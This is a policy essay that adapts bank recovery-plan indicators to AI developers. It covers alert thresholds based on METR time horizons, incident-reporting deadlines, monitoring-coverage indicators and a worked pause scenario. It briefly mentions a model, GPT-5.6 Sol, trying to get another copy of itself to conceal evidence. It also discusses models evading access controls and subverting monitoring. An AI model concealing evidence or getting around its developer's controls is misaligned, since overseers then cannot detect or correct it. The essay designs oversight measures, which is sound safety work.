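The bank in the earlier example loses roughly the same number of points each month, so it can add up its losses. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the developer instead halves the 32-hour line once for every doubling that fits into six months.

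Alert = 32 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ doubling time in months)

If task length doubles every four months, it doubles one and a half times in six months, and the alert should be set at about 11 hours. Other published doubling times give quite different alert levels. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's January re-estimate gave separate figures for the more recent periods.

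| Doubling time | What it measures | Where the alert belongs |
|---|---|---|
| About seven months | Growth in the 50% time horizon of frontier models since 2019 | About 18 hours |
| About four months (METR's figure is 131 days) | The same since 2023 | About 11 hours |
| 89 days | The same since 2024 | About 8 hours |

The first two rows use rounded months. With METR's unrounded figures of 196 and 131 days, the alerts would be at about 17 and 12 hours. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and that uncertainty alone would put the alert anywhere from 10 to 15 hours. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which covers the shortest period.

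Anyone setting a threshold can easily pick up the wrong number. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but the figure in the original paper was seven months.

Setting the alert too high is worse than setting it too low. If the developer sets it at 18 hours and the horizon doubles every 89 days, its models will reach 32 hours in about two and a half months, and roughly 75 hours by the time the safeguard is ready. If it sets the alert at 8 hours and growth turns out to be slow, it will have 14 months' notice and build the safeguard eight months before it needs to. Building early wastes money, but that is reasonable when the alert only starts work on a safeguard. An early alert would be harder to justify if it stopped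 a training run.

### What can go wrong with a doubling time

The calculation assumes that the past rate will continue. According to the Indian Express, METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. METR measured that 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores, not time horizons, but if a four-month doubling time shortened by the same factor, the alert would have to move from 11 hours to between 4 and 5. A developer should therefore recalculate whenever the pace changes rather than wait for an annual review.

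Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's trends since 2023 and since 2024 both include models that were still in that easier range, so part of the measured growth may not be a good guide to how fast models will get from 8 hours to 32.

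The threshold also depends on which work the developer measures. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. With a measure that grows this slowly, the developer could set its alert closer to the danger line.

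Which measure to use depends on the danger. Performance on messy real work at 80% reliability is probably the better guide to how much research AI can take over. METR's 50% measure seems more suitable for cyberattacks, because an attacker who can try again after each failure may need much less than 80% reliability.

Unlike the bank's threshold, the 11-hour alert has no safety margin yet. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If a model measured at 11 hours really has a horizon of 22 hours, the developer has about two months left instead of six. To cover an error of that size, the developer would have to set the alert below 6 hours.

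Models also improve in jumps. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. It added them to its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, two months apart, in December 2025 and February 2026. A developer with an alert at 8 or 11 hours would have gone from no breach to a clear breach in one release. Waiting for test results uses up more of the lead time, because METR needs at least one or two weeks for each evaluation.

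### The 16-hour limit

A developer must also be able to measure reliably at the level it has chosen. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. The developer could have seen its models pass an alert at 8 or 11 hours, but it could not have reliably confirmed that they had passed an alert at 18 hours or reached the 32-hour line that the alerts were meant to precede.

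The limit comes from the way METR calculates a horizon. It gives each model a set of tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For a strong model, that length is close to that of the longest tasks in the set, where there are few tasks to fit the curve to. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In January, it had 31 tasks of at least 8 hours and had timed people on only five. It relied on estimates for the others, and its analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

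METR's standard estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the changed data showed better performance. Fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate was about 7 hours. An alert set at 11 hours would have gone off on the standard estimate but not on either of the others.

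Longer tasks are the obvious remedy. According to Newsroom America, METR published an update in November with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the set METR was using in May. But long tasks are expensive to check, since a 32-hour task takes one person most of a working week. The update also includes work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

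Until a test can measure as far as the danger line, a developer could assume that its models will reach 32 hours six months after one passes the 11-hour alert, unless a reliable test shows otherwise. It could also treat any reading above the reliable range as a breach. Under both rules, the developer bears the consequences of poor measurement, and it has the most influence over how good the tests are. Without a rule like this, a model too capable to measure might count as having breached no threshold.

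### The margins developers use now

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a margin of this kind. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions, and sets an alert threshold below each one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response.

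The alert is meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the margin depends on how often those assessments happen. In version 1.0, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 instead requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another only if they have changed enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. The company may also run lighter tests between full assessments.

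The bank's margin allows for the time it needs to carry out its remedy, whereas Google DeepMind's alert is defined only by the time until the next assessment. If assessments were three months apart and a safeguard took six months to build, an alert could meet the definition and still come three months too late. The company is partly protected against this because it will not release a model externally until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, so a late alert would delay the release. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some precautions before a model reaches a critical level.

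The framework treats pace much as the EBA's guidelines do. Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate. It may also update an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for some dangers. Each marks a less serious harm that calls for its own precautions, whereas an amber light gives earlier warning of the same problem. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, the tracked level concerns attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

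The framework gives no figure for any alert threshold or for the size of the safety buffer. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone else. A bank's supervisor can ask why a threshold is 11% and not 10%, but people outside Google DeepMind can't question an alert threshold in the same way unless they know where it is set.

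### Numbers or descriptions

The EBA requires both numerical and qualitative indicators, but asks for graded warnings only for the numerical ones. Google DeepMind describes all its critical levels in words. For instance, a model reaches one level when it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Another level applies when AI has sped up progress "substantially" compared with the historical rate.

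Words like "substantially" leave a lot of room for disagreement. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi reports that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote, after METR's November report on the company, that this threshold appeared to have been crossed. Someone who accepted every figure in the report could still argue that a doubling of pace is not dramatic. A numerical threshold would settle what counts as a breach, although people could still disagree about the measurement.

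Numerical thresholds have a different weakness because they depend on the test. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and that of one GPT-4 version fell by more than half, although the models had not changed. A developer with a three-hour threshold would have recorded a breach by GPT-5 only because the tasks changed. A description such as "could automate the work of a research team" keeps its meaning when the tests change, and it is closer to what people fear.

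A description works best for defining the danger, and a number for setting an alert below it. The alert can also specify the version of the test, the scoring rule and what happens when a reading is out of range. A breach would oblige the developer to carry out a full assessment against the description. If the number was set too cautiously, the developer would do one unnecessary assessment. Google DeepMind already does something close to this, but its alerts can also draw on expert opinion, so even the alert may depend on a judgment made under pressure.

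## From a breach to a decision and an action

When a reading crosses its threshold, the firm has to tell the right people, decide what to do and act. Paragraphs 32 to 39 of the EBA's guidelines cover this sequence. They give banks strict deadlines for reporting the breach, but no fixed number of days for the decision.

### One breach at a bank

The bank in the earlier worked example had a CET1 threshold of 11.0% and a requirement, including buffers, of 9.5%. Suppose its ratio falls to 10.8% on a Monday. The bank must alert its management body by the end of Tuesday and its supervisor by the end of Wednesday. The second deadline applies even if management has not decided anything, so managers cannot delay the notification by putting off the decision.

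Management must report its decision to the supervisor "promptly", which is the least strictly timed step in the procedure. A bank could meet both deadlines and still deliberate for weeks, although its supervisor would know about the breach and could press for a decision.

If the bank decides to act, it must send the supervisor an action plan that lists credible options and gives dates for remedying the breach. The example bank might plan to sell new shares over four months. At its expected loss of 0.25 percentage points a month, its ratio would be 9.8% when the money arrived, still above the requirement. The bank can also use measures outside its recovery plan. The EBA counts ordinary business decisions as options, so the response could be as mild as slowing lending or as drastic as selling a subsidiary.

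If the bank decides not to act, its explanation must, where appropriate, show how the indicator will recover without recovery measures. The example bank might explain that the ratio will rise to 11.2% next month, once its auditors have verified profits that it has earned but cannot yet count as capital. The supervisor can check that claim a month later, but could not check a statement that management was comfortable with the position.

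The supervisor also checks whether the bank escalated the breach on time, whether managers at the right level discussed it and whether their reasoning holds up. It can request the full set of indicators, including those the bank has not breached, because a fall in capital while deposits are stable is a different problem from the same fall while depositors are leaving. If the breach concerns MREL, the supervisor also informs the resolution authority.

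Read literally, the bank's first deadline runs from the breach, not from when someone notices it. A bank that calculated an indicator once a quarter could miss the deadline by weeks without knowing. The EBA therefore tells banks to monitor their indicators at an adequate frequency.

### Working out the effect of each option

Before their repeal, the OCC's guidelines focused less on deadlines than on preparation. They called for "timely notice" of any breach, with enough information for management to take corrective action. Staff had to escalate every breach inside the bank, but the bank had to notify the OCC only of significant ones. The bank's recovery plan had to explain how it would decide which breaches were significant.

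The EU rules have no such filter. An AI developer with many noisy indicators might want one, to avoid swamping a regulator with trivial breaches. But its staff would then have to judge whether a breach was significant just when they had the most reason to play it down. The developer could avoid this by classifying each indicator by significance in advance.

For every recovery option, the OCC wanted an assessment of the effect on:

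- capital, liquidity, funding and profitability;
- the bank's main legal entities, critical operations and core business lines, including its reputation;
- its risk profile, both financial and non-financial;
- any legal, market or regulatory obstacle that the bank would have to clear first.

The plan also had to explain how the bank would keep its critical operations running while it used the option, and name the people who would carry out management's decision. A bank that sells its payments business, for instance, raises money but may lose staff and systems that its other businesses need. The OCC warned in 2024 that managers who ignored such operational difficulties could not tell whether an option was credible.

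This preparation takes a lot of staff time. The OCC estimated the paperwork under its amended guidelines, including testing, at about 32,000 hours per bank, or roughly a year's work for 16 people.

### Reporting deadlines in AI law

AI developers already face deadlines for reporting some events to governments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the European Union's deadlines for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers sign the Code voluntarily. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) states that those that do not sign must show by other means that they meet the same obligations under the EU's AI Act.

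California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU bank guidelines | Breach of an indicator | One business day to management, one more to the supervisor |
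| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | The same for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| | The same for a death | 10 days |
| | The same for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |
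| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU deadlines also apply when a developer thinks it reasonably likely, but has not confirmed, that its model caused the event. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. It must file a final report within 60 days after the resolution.

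These reports differ from those that banks file in what they must say about the response. In its first report under the European Commission's Code, a developer describes the harm, the chain of events and what it has done or intends to do about them, "if anything". A developer that plans no response can therefore report that fact, whereas a bank would have to defend it. An analysis of the root cause can follow later. In November 2025, the Commission published a template with fields for the same information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The basic report under the RAISE Act covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but has no required entry for the developer's response.

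A June 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long a government can wait to hear of an incident. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. A bank that discovered a breach on Monday 31 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the incident, and had two business days to report it would have notified its supervisor by 2 September. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September and a five-day deadline on 5 September. Ordinary reports under the AI rules in the table go to authorities in Europe, California and New York, so this comparison concerns speed and does not imply that OpenAI broke any of those rules.

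More than a month also passed between the incident and OpenAI's discovery of it. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident doesn't cover that period, so a developer that seldom checks its records may go a long time without having to report anything. The bank rule is better here because its deadline runs from the breach. An AI developer would need frequent, automatic readings to follow such a rule. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that monitoring systems without steady funding become periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

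### Does any duty start from an indicator?

Harm triggers most of these duties, so a developer reports only after the damage has occurred. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, for example, covers events that lead to death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or violations of fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Three provisions are closer to the bank model.

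The RAISE Act and California's law both count a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. The behavior must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence would be an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could argue that they did not demonstrate a materially higher risk. A bank indicator leaves less room for that argument because the bank sets a numerical threshold beforehand.

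The RAISE Act also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Because these summaries follow a schedule, a sharp rise in risk just after one could go unreported until the next, unless it also counted as an incident. The reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

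Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code is the closest match. Before releasing a model, a developer writes a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or if a near miss or a change in the model materially undermines the explanation, the developer must update the report, which requires a full new risk assessment. A developer could list the failure of its internal monitoring as a condition, and that condition would work much like a recovery indicator.

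The deadlines are much weaker, though. The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and the measure sets no limit in days between the event and the approval. The developer must give the EU's AI Office access within five business days of approving the update. It may delay access by up to 15 more business days to help bring a model to market, if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. But if the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

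The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model nearing a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. This framework connects an indicator to an action more directly than the incident laws do.

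The incident laws still help an indicator system indirectly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers it essential that companies continuously record information that might point to a coming incident, because such evidence is easily lost. A developer that keeps those records already has much of the data it would need for early-warning indicators.

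### Actions a developer could prepare

A firm can act on a breach more easily if it has already worked out what it could do. Mengesha finds that developers' safety policies contain clear triggers, named decision bodies and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks its required safeguards, but do not show the reasoning that would lead from a signal to a particular response. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would state the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it, so that other organizations could learn before a crisis what a developer intended to do.

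A developer's plan would need an entry for each action the developer might take. The times below are rough estimates based on how companies run these systems, and a real plan should replace them with times measured in drills.

| Action | Time needed | Main cost | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Minutes to hours | Lost revenue and complaints from legitimate users | Yes, within hours |
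| Stop a training run | Minutes to hours | Idle chips and a later release | Yes, from the last saved copy |
| End internal use | Hours for staff; perhaps days for every automated job | Slower engineering and the loss of any system that relies on the model | Yes, but the model's past work stays in place |
| Withdraw a model | Hours to switch it off; weeks if customers need notice | Lost revenue, broken contracts and customers' products that stop working | Yes for a model on the developer's servers, though customers may not return |

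Restricting access is the mildest action. The developer might block one subject, turn off the model's ability to use other software, or limit the model to customers it has vetted. The developer can do this quickly when the danger comes from users, but it does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

The cost of stopping a training run comes mostly from idle chips. If a run uses 50,000 chips at $3 per chip per hour, each idle day costs $3.6 million, and a ten-day stop costs $36 million. If the developer saves a copy of the model every three hours, the interruption destroys at most $450,000 worth of computation. The developer can reduce the cost of the stop by giving the chips other work, but the pause achieves very little if that work is training another version of the same model.

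To end internal use of a model, the company can cut off staff by changing their permissions. It also has to find every automated job that uses the model, and these may run under many accounts on many servers. The OCC's question about critical operations applies here, because if the model also checks the company's network for intruders, switching it off removes a protection and the plan needs a replacement. Code the model has already written stays in the company's systems, so when the concern is sabotage, the company also has to review that code.

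Withdrawing a model raises a similar problem for customers. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages may need a substitute before it can safely stop using it. The developer could offer an older version, but that version might have weaker safeguards. The developer should compare versions and agree on arrangements with customers in advance, since an emergency leaves little time to do this with thousands of them.

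In response to a commenter's concern, the OCC said that testing a recovery plan does not necessarily mean carrying out an option, so a bank does not have to sell a business to test whether it could. An AI developer can go further at little expense by stopping a training run for an hour, or turning off internal access for one team, and timing each step.

### Conditions for resuming

A bank's breach ends when its CET1 ratio rises back above the threshold. A dangerous capability does not usually go away during a pause, because a model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to a month later. A developer that waited for the capability indicator to fall might wait forever, so the condition for resuming has to concern something the developer can change, such as the strength of its safeguards or the fault behind an incident.

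Each action needs a condition for ending it, though the reasons differ. Without one, the company may lift a restriction on access as soon as enough customers complain, or keep it after it is no longer needed. A halted training run gets more expensive every day, so the pressure to restart grows whether or not anyone has solved the problem. When a company stops using a model internally, the managers who decide when to resume may be the ones whose work has slowed down. After a withdrawal, customers need to know whether to wait for the model or rebuild their products around another one.

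A clear condition for restarting also makes a pause easier to begin, because managers who fear they could never justify restarting have a good reason to explain away the breach.

The developer must be able to check the condition for ending the pause while the pause is in force. A rule that internal use may resume after a week of normal monitoring does not work if the pause leaves nothing to monitor. The developer can avoid this problem by running test jobs first and then restoring use in stages. It should also set a date by which, if the condition is still unmet, management must look for another solution, such as retraining from an earlier copy of the model.

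Someone other than the head of research or product should confirm that the developer has met the condition. The European Commission's Code describes a workable division of roles among a board committee that oversees risk, executives who are responsible for the risks because they run research or products, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors those risks and runs neither research nor products. That separate executive could send the alert at the start of a pause and check the evidence at the end.

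### A schedule for an invented developer

The schedule below combines these pieces for an invented developer, using illustrative levels. For every breach, the risk officer alerts management and the board's risk committee within one business day, and notifies an outside supervisor within one more business day. The decision deadline is counted from the alert to management. As at a bank, management must take the listed action or explain to the supervisor why it will not.

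| Indicator | Warning level | Breach level | Decision deadline | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon of the model in training, on a fixed set of tasks | 11 hours; work on a monitoring system begins | 32 hours, or a reading beyond the test's reliable range, before the monitoring system is ready | Two business days | Stop the training run | The monitoring system passes an outside test |
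| Share of dangerous test requests that the filters block | Below 99% | Below 97% | One business day | Restrict access to vetted customers | At least 99% in two weekly tests with new requests |
| Share of the model's internal actions that reach the monitor each day | Below 98% | Below 95% | One business day | End internal use | Review of all missed actions; test jobs from every server reach the monitor; then a week at one-tenth of normal use with at least 98% |
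| Confirmed attempts by the model to get around access controls | One in a week | Three in a week, or one that succeeds | One business day | End internal use | Cause found and fixed; no repeat when staff rerun the same tasks |
| Harm outside the company | One near miss | One case of serious harm involving the model | Same day | Withdraw the model | A corrected version passes tests based on the cause, and an outside reviewer agrees |

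Suppose the model takes a million actions a day inside the company. On Monday, 97% of them reach the monitor and 30,000 do not. The developer sees this reading on Tuesday morning. It is a warning, so engineers start looking for the cause. On Tuesday the share falls to 94%, with 60,000 missed actions, and the reading on Wednesday morning confirms a breach.

The risk officer alerts management and the board committee at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, so management has until 11 a.m. on Thursday to decide. By then the engineers have found a group of new servers that send no records to the monitor. The head of research proposes turning off only those servers so that everyone else can keep working.

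A supervisor might accept such a proposal if the new servers explained the whole breach, but they account for only 20,000 of Tuesday's missed actions, and nobody can explain the other 40,000. Turning the servers off would raise the monitored share to about 96%, above the breach level but still below the warning level. Management decides at 4 p.m. on Wednesday to end internal use of the model. The plan shows that the model also scans the network for intruders at night, so an older model takes over that job.

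Staff lose access within an hour, but the last automated job runs until midday on Thursday. The risk officer notifies the outside supervisor the same day and sends an action plan with dates. By then about 140,000 actions since Monday have gone unmonitored. The developer recovers their records from the servers and runs them through the monitor on Friday. It flags 60, and staff who read them find nothing harmful. They do find the second fault, which the narrower response would have left in place. A logging program drops records when a job runs for more than six hours.

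Engineers repair both faults over the weekend. On Monday, test jobs from every server reach the monitor, and the risk officer approves a restart. The model returns on Tuesday at one-tenth of normal use. The monitored share stays above 98% for seven days, and full use resumes the following Tuesday, two weeks after the breach.

None of the AI incident laws would have required a report, because the missed actions caused no harm and involved no deception. If the developer sold the model in the EU and had listed a monitoring failure among its conditions under Measure 7.6, it would have had to update its Model Report. If the developer had taken two weeks to complete and approve the update, the AI Office might not have seen it until a week after the model returned to full use.

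## How bank indicators have performed under stress

The hypothetical developer's monitoring indicator detected a fault, and its managers acted the same day. Real banks have a more mixed record. Supervisors have published some evidence on whether recovery indicators gave warning in time, but much less on how banks responded to the warnings.

### The EBA's survey of supervisors

The EBA's 2021 guidelines give only one sentence to its 2020 survey, which covered the Covid-19 outbreak and earlier crises at individual banks, and they don't report the questions, the number of replies or the results. The EBA's *Draft Revised Guidelines on recovery plan indicators* (2021), which went out for consultation that March, has much the same sentence. The survey itself ought to be the best single source, because supervisors can see breaches that the public can't.

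The EBA guidelines name three faults. Banks often breached their indicators too late, the indicators often had no forward-looking element, such as a projection of future capital, and banks often set thresholds too close to the legal requirements. The EBA attributes these findings to practical experience in general, which presumably includes the survey, and gives no frequency more precise than "often".

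The second and third faults help explain the first. A capital indicator without a projection is bound to be late, and setting its threshold just above the requirement makes it later still. In 2021 the EBA asked banks to correct both faults, which they can do without giving up indicators.

### Late warnings in the pandemic

The European Central Bank's supervisory arm, ECB Banking Supervision, directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks. It reported in *COVID-19 exposes weaknesses in banks' recovery plans* (2021) that macroeconomic and market-based indicators were too backward-looking. Only 28% of significant banks had reported a breach of a relevant macroeconomic indicator by 31 August 2020, although estimates in July had already pointed to a fall of more than 12% in euro area output in the second quarter, by far the largest on record.

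Part of the delay comes from the data, since official GDP figures come out only after a quarter has ended. A bank that had used forecasts, or daily figures such as card payments, would have known sooner. Rating downgrades, which ECB Banking Supervision gives as an example of a slow market-based indicator, are also delayed because the agency must first finish its review.

In the EBA's consultation, some banks and industry bodies argued that a breach of a macroeconomic indicator should not automatically be reported to the supervisor, because a bank can do little about GDP. The EBA disagreed because a bank may need to respond to a threat even if it can't influence the cause. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a developer may have to respond to another company's release or to a newly published attack on its own safeguards.

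ECB Banking Supervision said it was crucial to follow up breaches properly, but did not report how many breaches led to action. Governments and central banks were supporting borrowers and lenders heavily in 2020. The pandemic was therefore a better test of the banks' warning indicators than of how banks respond to a breach.

### Where banks had set their thresholds

ECB Banking Supervision also compared the thresholds in banks' recovery plans from year to year. The table combines two of its reports, *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans (cycle 2018/19)* and *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans*. The second covers the plans that 93 banks submitted in 2019, the last before the pandemic. "Guidance" is extra capital that the supervisor recommends on top of the buffers but does not legally require.

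| Position of the CET1 recovery threshold | 2017 plans | 2018 plans | 2019 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the bank's own minimum requirement | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Within the buffers | 32% | 18% | 20% |
| Within the guidance | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| Above the guidance | 29% | 34% | 50% |

Half the banks had a threshold above every layer of required and recommended capital when the pandemic began, up from 29% two years earlier. ECB Banking Supervision attributes some of the improvement in recovery plans to having shown banks how they compared with others. But one bank in five still had a threshold that it would breach only after starting to use up its buffers.

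Liquidity thresholds left less room above the legal minimum, especially at the largest banks. The average threshold for the Liquidity Coverage Ratio was 102% at global systemically important banks, against 119% at small domestic lenders. With a 102% threshold, the bank in the earlier example, which expected net outflows of €16 billion, would have only €0.32 billion more in liquid assets than the legal minimum when it breached the threshold. If depositors were withdrawing €0.5 billion a day, that surplus would be gone in less than a day, but current EU rules give the bank up to two business days to tell its supervisor. Average early-warning levels were at 110% or higher, so managers would have had about two and a half days' notice of the breach if they checked the ratio daily.

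Banks' recovery plans contained an average of about 14 indicators in 2017 and about 22 in 2019, but the extra indicators did not prevent the late warnings of 2020.

A threshold can also be too low because the bank overestimates its remedies. ECB Banking Supervision recalculated what the 2019 plans would deliver if banks could neither raise capital nor sell subsidiaries. On average, banks would have recovered 60% less capital than they had expected. Without wholesale funding, they would have lost 27% of their liquidity recovery capacity and taken six months instead of three to raise half of the planned amount. These figures are based on assumed conditions, not on what happened in 2020.

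A slower remedy needs an earlier warning, and so a higher threshold. In the earlier worked example, a bank that needed four months to raise capital set its threshold at 11.0%. If it needed eight months, the formula would give 12.0%. For 37.5% of the banks, two options supplied 80% of the overall recovery capacity, so one closed market could make a carefully chosen threshold useless. An AI developer whose only prepared response is to fall back on an older model has the same weakness, and should check that the older model is still safe to use.

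### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is the most fully documented public case of managers under pressure from repeated warnings. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, a long review published in December 2023 by the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), gives dates for most of the signals and describes how the bank responded. In its account of the recovery plan, FINMA does not say whether the bank breached any of the plan's indicators. The nearest equivalent is the bank's contingency funding plan, which had three levels of escalation.

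| Date | Signal | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Losses had weakened the parent bank's capital; FINMA told the board to prepare emergency measures | Began to prepare individual measures from its recovery plan only after several requests |
| During 2022 | Rating downgrades, wider CDS spreads and lower limits from some money market funds | Needed several weeks to estimate what a further downgrade would do to its liquidity |
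| Third quarter of 2022 | Liquidity Coverage Ratio averaged 192% | Held far more liquid assets than the law required |
| 1–5 October 2022 | Rumors of a collapse on social media, followed by mass withdrawals | Activated level 1 of the funding plan on 3 October and level 2 two days later |
| 1 November 2022 | About 92 billion Swiss francs (CHF) withdrawn in October | Activated level 3, which made the chief executive responsible, but put off far-reaching measures |
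| December 2022 | Withdrawals for the quarter approached CHF 138 billion | Came close several times to using central bank emergency facilities, then decided against it |
| 15 March 2023 | Withdrawals accelerated again | Asked for emergency facilities overnight |

Market prices, ratings and the supervisor's own concerns were all warning signs months before the withdrawals. The Swiss Parliament's inquiry dates the early stages of the crisis from autumn 2022, about half a year after FINMA's April instruction.

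The Liquidity Coverage Ratio gave hardly any warning at Credit Suisse. According to FINMA, the bank met every regulatory liquidity requirement up to 15 March 2023, days before it would have become insolvent without help. This was partly because FINMA had lowered its requirement in October 2022, from a ratio of 150% to the general minimum of 100% plus a buffer of CHF 25 billion. A recovery threshold near 150% would probably have been breached that autumn, while an automatic trigger at the legal minimum would have activated too late.

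The ratio assumed deposit outflows of CHF 91 billion over 30 days, almost exactly what clients withdrew in October, but they withdrew another CHF 46 billion by the end of the year. The investment bank lost 81% of its deposits in the quarter, while outflows in Switzerland were 24%. Wealthy clients with very large deposits withdrew their money much faster than the ratio assumed.

FINMA adds that the bank's ability to keep making payments depended on the foreign exchange the parent bank held to settle payments and securities trades, not on the ratio. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by tracking the average share of dangerous requests its filters block. The average could stay at 99% while the filters failed badly on one subject or in one language.

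Credit Suisse escalated fairly quickly, reaching level 2 within five days of the first rumors and level 3 within about a month, but it was much slower to act. Managers worried that selling assets would reduce future earnings and cause another downgrade. They did not want to make deep cuts in the business units before settling the bank's new strategy, and they feared clients would see emergency borrowing as a sign of weakness. None of these reasons was foolish, but together they gave managers a case for waiting at every stage.

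The managers also lacked the information to act well. FINMA reports that the bank regularly underestimated withdrawals and overestimated the effect of its own measures, sometimes by a wide margin. The bank set up a system to check whether staff had carried out the planned measures, but only after repeated pressure. FINMA had been receiving daily liquidity figures since the end of July, so a shortage of readings was not the main problem.

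FINMA had approved the bank's recovery plan. At the end of 2021, it told the bank to account better for how long the plan's measures would take. When the bank tried to use some of them in 2022, the sale prices it could get were far below those in the plan, and for some businesses it found no buyer in time. Managers refused other measures, such as selling parts of wealth management or listing the Swiss bank on the stock market, because these affected the core strategy.

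FINMA was reviewing its own work as well as the bank's, so it had some reason to emphasize its demands and the bank's delays. Its account also raises a question about its own effectiveness, because it pressed the bank for almost a year, in increasingly urgent terms, and the bank still did not do enough. If a supervisor can only ask a bank for its reasons, the bank may keep giving reasons without acting.

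The Credit Suisse crisis had mainly non-financial origins. FINMA (2023) blames the loss of confidence on poor execution of the bank's strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. The indicators on the EBA's minimum list would capture these problems mainly as operational losses, after they had cost the bank money. An AI developer would need to track repeated control failures well before they caused serious damage.

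### Silicon Valley Bank

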